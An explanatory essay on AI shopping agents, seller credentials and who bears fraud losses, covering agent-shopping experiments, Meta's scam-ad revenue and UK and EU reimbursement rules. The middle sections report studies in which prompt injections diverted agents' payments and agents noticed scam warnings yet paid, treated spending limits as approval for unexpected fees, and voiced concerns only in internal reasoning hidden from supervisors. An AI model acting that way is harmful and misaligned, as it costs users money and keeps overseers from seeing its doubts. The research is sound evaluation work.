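When Meta bought Moltbook in March, one of its executives praised a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Decoder. Linking an agent to its owner helps only if the owner controls it. If someone had used one of the exposed tokens to run a scam, the link would have pointed to an innocent owner.

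Companies also risk the reverse mistake when they let agents use employees' login details, a practice that Otsuka and colleagues criticise. If such an agent deletes a customer's records, the deletion appears in the log under the employee's name. Giving the agent its own credentials would protect the employee, as long as the agent used them.

### Whether endorsements sway shopping agents

If agents do more of people's shopping, sellers will want badges that make agents more likely to choose their products. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested how tags affect agents' choices in a mock online shop. In each trial, an agent chose one of eight products from a single category, such as toothpaste or fitness watches, for a typical customer. They shuffled the products, varied their prices and ratings, and randomly assigned tags such as "Overall Pick" and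 "Sponsored". They ran about 500 trials for each model in each of eight categories.

From the results they estimated how a tag would affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

| Model | With "Sponsored" | With "Overall Pick" | Price rise that would cancel out "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 138% |

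With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller whose $20 product got the "Overall Pick" tag could charge about $38 and still sell as many. The tag multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 2.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.2 for GPT-4.1 and 6.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had assigned the tag at random, so it carried no information about the product, but the agents had no way to detect this. On a real shopping site, some trust in the platform's recommendation may be reasonable.

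The tag still influenced the agents when they received the products as plain structured data with no images. The effect therefore doesn't come from how the tag looks, and replacing web pages with data feeds would not remove it. The tag mattered much less when Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position and put price first. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) likewise found that models weigh information about Amazon sellers very differently but readily adjust to prompts.

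### Whether false claims fool them

The platform assigns an "Overall Pick" tag, whereas Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested claims that sellers make up. In this simulated market, customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards (a restaurant might falsely claim a place in the Michelin guide), fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections.

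These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, though a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-2507, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injections often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business, and the small models also paid it more when it falsely claimed to have won awards or to be popular.

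Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted fake awards, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A scammer might therefore get an agent to accept an offer by replying first, without a badge or any false claims.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used more realistic scams in *ScamWorld*. They rebuilt 363 scam websites that people had reported, along with 53 legitimate ones, and gave agents ordinary tasks such as booking a rental. Each scam site showed a warning sign before the agent paid or handed over information. GPT-5.6 Luna went ahead anyway in 11% of the scams, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash in 18% each, Kimi K3 in 23%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%.

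Fake trust marks do not seem to explain these failures. When Wu and colleagues removed invented reviews, seals and team pages from some of the sites, three of the models fell for the scams 5 percentage points more often. The difference was not statistically conclusive. If it is real, the agents may have treated the fake seals as a reason for suspicion, which would be sensible in this test because some of the fake marks appeared only on scam sites.

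A bigger problem was that agents noticed danger and carried on. In 45% of the cases where they were scammed, they had mentioned a risk specific to that site. One questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private individual, then paid it. Agents often cited the user's request as their reason for going ahead, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. A mandate that named the permitted payee would have blocked the deposit even if the agent decided to pay it.

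The agents complied with 28% of the scams that asked for payment but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers may have trained them to protect passwords more thoroughly than money.

Logs would not always show an agent's doubts. Wu and colleagues found 220 cases in which an agent raised a specific concern near the end and also wrote a message with its final action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the model's internal reasoning but in none of its messages, so a supervisor who read only the messages would have missed it.

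### Whether newer models do better

Newer models make fewer simple shopping mistakes. When Allouah and colleagues offered models products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose the higher-rated one 71.7% of the time, compared with about 16% for GPT-4.1. But size may matter as much as age. The two small models that were swayed by fake awards in *Magentic Marketplace* came out after GPT-4.1, which was mostly unaffected.

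An update can also replace one bias with another. Allouah and colleagues found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while the final version favoured the top row. A seller or scammer who had learned how to appeal to the first version would have to work it out again, but anyone who had tested that version for safety would also have to repeat the tests.

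The 2026 results cannot show a trend, because *ScamWorld* used different tasks from the 2025 experiments. Several of the models it tested, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are from their makers' cheaper ranges, so the strongest models may do better. *ScamWorld* also did not test people on the same sites, so it does not show whether delegating a purchase to an agent is riskier than making it oneself.

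The agents seem to fall for scams more from inattention than from an inability to recognise them. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, they recognised 97% of the scams, including 95% of those they had fallen for. In the three models tested, a one-sentence reminder that some websites may be scams cut the share they fell for by 24 percentage points, though it also lowered the share of legitimate tasks they completed by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

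Agents may not check a seller even when they have a way to do so. Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 attempts. For a seller's credential to protect whoever a shopping agent is buying for, ordinary code will have to check it before every payment, whether or not the agent requests the check.

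## Who pays when a mark is false

Ordinary code can confirm that a seller's credential is valid, but not that the issuer checked the seller before granting it. Whether issuers do that work depends largely on what they lose when they make a mistake. An issuer that charges for each badge earns money from everyone it accepts, including scammers, while the scammers' victims bear the loss. TRUSTe had this problem with its website seals.

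Suppose an issuer has 1,000 applicants a year, 50 of them scammers. It charges each applicant it accepts $96 a year, the price of a blue check at $8 a month. Each scammer with a badge takes $5,000 from victims. For $10 per applicant, the issuer could screen everyone and catch 40 of the 50 scammers.

| Share of victims' losses the issuer pays | Issuer's profit without the check | Issuer's profit with the check |
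|---|---|---|
| 0% | $96,000 | $82,160 |
| 10% | $71,000 | $77,160 |
| 100% | −$154,000 | $32,160 |

An issuer that pays none of the losses is $13,840 worse off if it checks, because it spends $10,000 and loses 40 fees. In general, checking pays if

*b* × *p* × (*xL* − *f*) > *k*

where *b* is the share of applicants who are scammers, *p* the share of those that the check catches, *x* the share of losses the issuer pays, *L* the loss per scammer, *f* the fee and *k* the cost of checking one applicant. Here *x* has to exceed only about 7%. A rule can therefore make an issuer careful without making it pay for everything. Reputation could have the same effect, but it did little to discipline TRUSTe.

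### What Meta earned from scam advertising

The best evidence of how a platform weighs such costs comes from advertising, not badges. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in a story included on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year.

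Meta banned an advertiser only if its software rated the advertiser at least 95% likely to be a fraudster. An advertiser rated 90% likely could stay but had to pay more for its ads. Meta said the surcharge was meant to make suspects less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly. According to one document, the team that vetted advertisers in early 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not a hard limit.

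Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. According to one document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but gave no corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

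Meta could evidently cut fraud when it tried. In the second half of 2024, a special team reduced the share of Meta's China revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary.

The documents mention an SEC investigation into Meta's ads for financial scams, but the SEC did not answer Reuters' questions about it. Later in November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that could make platforms cover some fraud losses. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator says in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* that it will publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims.

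### Britain makes both banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into sending money from their own account. The victim's bank pays the refund, and the bank that received the money covers half of it. Banks must refund up to £85,000 per claim, but they may deduct up to £100 and may refuse customers who did not take enough care. The rules exclude international payments, payments to crypto exchanges and disputes with genuine sellers over quality or delivery.

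The receiving bank is in much the same position as a badge issuer because it accepted the scammer as a customer. Before the change, it had little financial reason to worry about what that customer did to other banks' customers.

By March 2026, banks had returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They had rejected 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that losses from these scams were about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on preventing fraud.

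The rules applied to every bank at once, so there was no control group. But losses fell most at the banks that previously had the highest fraud rates, as one would expect if the new liability was working. Some fraud probably moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Scams involving foreign accounts grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that if the rules caused all of that growth, their net benefit is between −£4 million and £8 million a year, even after allowing for a likely fall in scams that victims have yet to report. It thinks the true figure is higher, because fraud would probably have grown without the rules.

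Online platforms pay nothing under this scheme, although 69% of cases and 30% of losses start on them.

### The EU would make some platforms pay

The EU's Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. In early November the regulation still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication.

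The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives victims of authorised fraud a narrower right to a refund than Britain does. A bank must refund a consumer who paid because a fraudster posed as that bank using its communication channels, if the consumer then told the bank and the police. The refund has no cap, but this rule does not cover scams involving a fake shop or a fake drug company. A customer can also get a refund if a bank failed in its duty to monitor payments for fraud.

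A platform may have to compensate a bank for such refunds if the fraud arose from content the platform hosted. The bank has to show that the platform knew about the illegal content, or had facts from which a careful business would have recognised it, and did not act quickly. Platforms do not have to search for fraud, but banks must report fraudulent content to them, so the bank of a scammer's later victim should have a stronger claim than the bank of the first.

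The largest platforms also have a narrow duty to check advertisers. Before they run an ad for a regulated financial service, they must ask for the advertiser's authorisation details and try to check them against official registers. As with a .bank address, the check covers something that a public record can confirm.

### Card disputes

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have long let a cardholder's bank reverse a disputed payment, called a chargeback. The usual grounds are that the goods never came, they were not as described, or the cardholder did not authorise the payment. The deadline is often about 120 days. If the cardholder wins, the seller's bank returns the money and tries to recover it from the seller. If the seller has disappeared, that bank normally bears the loss, so it has a reason to be careful about which sellers it signs up.

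Whether a person or an agent placed the order does not affect a claim that the goods never arrived. But a cardholder's claim that they did not authorise a payment is harder to settle when an agent placed the order, because they did authorise the agent to do something.

### One disputed payment

Suppose Ana asks her agent to buy a refurbished laptop for no more than 600 pounds or euros. The agent finds Northgate Laptops, which has a valid "verified seller" credential, and pays 500. Northgate is a fraud and sends nothing. The table shows who would probably bear the loss in this case and in two variations.

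| What happened | British bank transfer | EU bank transfer under the new regulation | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer never checked Northgate, and the agent kept to Ana's limit | Both banks, if tricking an agent counts as tricking Ana | Ana, unless a bank's fraud monitoring failed | Northgate's bank |
| The agent paid 900 | Ana's bank, if the payment counts as unauthorised | Ana's bank, on the same condition | Northgate's bank |
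| Ana looked at the offer and approved it | Both banks, less up to £100 | Ana, unless a bank's fraud monitoring failed | Northgate's bank |

The British rules protect Ana most clearly if she approved the payment herself. They define the fraud as deceiving a consumer into authorising a payment, but nobody deceived Ana directly when the agent chose Northgate. A bank could argue that she authorised her agent to buy from any seller it chose. She could answer that she authorised a purchase from a real shop. The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which closed on 6 October 2026, asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for payments by agents, so the question is still open.

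If the agent paid 900, Ana can say she never consented. The EU text treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party started or changed it without the user's consent, but doesn't say whether a user's own agent is a third party. Under the text, the bank has to prove that she agreed, and a correct login or fingerprint is not necessarily enough. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day.

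A bank-enforced spending limit would avoid this argument. The EU text requires banks to let customers set spending limits and to refuse payments above them. If someone raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours, unless the customer has already changed or switched off the delay. If a scammer talked an agent into raising Ana's limit, the agent would then have to wait, and the bank would notify Ana at once.

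The answers in the table are the same whether or not the issuer checked Northgate. If it didn't, Ana or a bank could try to sue the issuer, but the issuer's terms of service may well say that nobody should rely on the credential. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the same problem along the whole chain, where the AI provider, the payment app, the bank and others may each call themselves a mere technical intermediary, leaving the customer with contracts that all place responsibility on someone else.

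Under the EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures and websites are liable for damage they cause by negligently failing to meet their duties. If a company has "qualified" status, the law presumes it was negligent unless it proves otherwise. Companies can limit their liability by telling customers in advance about the limits on a certificate's use. If a similar rule covered Northgate's credential, the issuer would have to show what it had checked.

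### How liability affects honest applicants

Britain's experience supports making issuers liable. Banks told Frontier Economics that the reimbursement rules were an important reason they had strengthened their controls on incoming as well as outgoing payments.

A liable issuer may protect itself by turning people away. Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example are hobbyists with so little on record that the check catches only 25 of the 50 scammers. If the issuer had to pay all the losses, it would lose $41,400 a year even with the check. It could refuse all hobbyists, 950 of whom are honest, or raise its fee from $96 to about $139. It could also demand passports and face scans, which would reduce applicants' privacy. If it paid only 10% of the losses, it would still make about $71,000 and have no reason to exclude anyone.

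Among British banks, costs weigh more heavily on smaller and growing firms. At one firm, reimbursement costs rose by 2.6% of revenue. Firms also worry that others will stop serving riskier customers. After one year, Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that firms had left the market or stopped entering it, but such effects could take longer to appear.

A cap on liability limits the exposure of small issuers, and it need not cost victims much. Britain's £85,000 cap covers more than 99% of qualifying claims in full. Making the issuer pay only a share of each loss has a similar effect, but somebody has to bear the rest. If the victim does, the rule improves the issuer's incentives without fully compensating the victim. Britain dealt with this by splitting the bill between two companies.

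### Audits and revocation deadlines

To hold an issuer liable for a faulty check, a victim needs evidence of what the issuer did. The reliability profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose would supply some of that evidence, since each profile would carry a signature tying it to its evidence and validity period. An auditor could then work out whether a credential should still have been valid on the day of a disputed payment.

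The payment needs a record too. Ashfords recommends keeping the user's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on, any warning signs, and why the agent did or did not ask for confirmation. In Ana's case, that record could settle whether the agent ignored a complaint about Northgate. It would also reveal a lot about her spending, so companies would have to guard it.

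An audit has its own incentive problem if the issuer chooses and pays the auditor, as TRUSTe's customers chose and paid TRUSTe. A regulator could assign auditors instead and pay them from a levy on all issuers.

A deadline for revocation would limit the damage from a bad check. An agent that cheats five people an hour out of $500 each steals $2,500 if the issuer revokes its credential after an hour, and $60,000 if revocation takes a day. Platforms have sometimes taken much longer. In October 2024, someone hijacked the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. About a month later, a former colleague told her that he had lost C$40,000, and at least four others had lost money by the time Meta took the account down.

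The law could make an issuer liable for all losses from, say, one hour after it receives a credible report. Under the EU text, payment card customers similarly bear no losses after they report a card stolen, unless they are committing fraud themselves. Such a rule for issuers would give them a strong reason to answer complaints without making them pay for frauds they could not have foreseen, so they would have less reason to turn newcomers away. But a dishonest competitor could get an honest agent suspended by filing false reports. The EU text deals with a related risk: it lets the receiving bank return a payment on reasonable suspicion, but requires it to do so only when the evidence of fraud is strong and undisputed. An issuer could likewise suspend a credential briefly on reasonable suspicion and revoke it only on strong evidence.

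### Published error rates

Regulators could also require issuers to publish how many scammers they accept, how many honest applicants they reject and how long they take to revoke a credential. Britain's regulator began doing something similar in October 2023, publishing figures on fraud and reimbursement at the largest banks. The banks used the figures to compare themselves with one another, but Frontier Economics found little evidence that publication changed how the banks dealt with fraud or which bank customers chose. Publication seems a weak substitute for liability, though relying parties could use the figures to decide which issuers their software should accept.

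The error rate an issuer reports also depends on what it counts as an error. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest included ads for fake concert tickets and job offers from scammers posing as big technology companies. An issuer that investigates few complaints will also report few scams. Outsiders could measure errors better by applying for credentials under false names and publishing how often they succeed.
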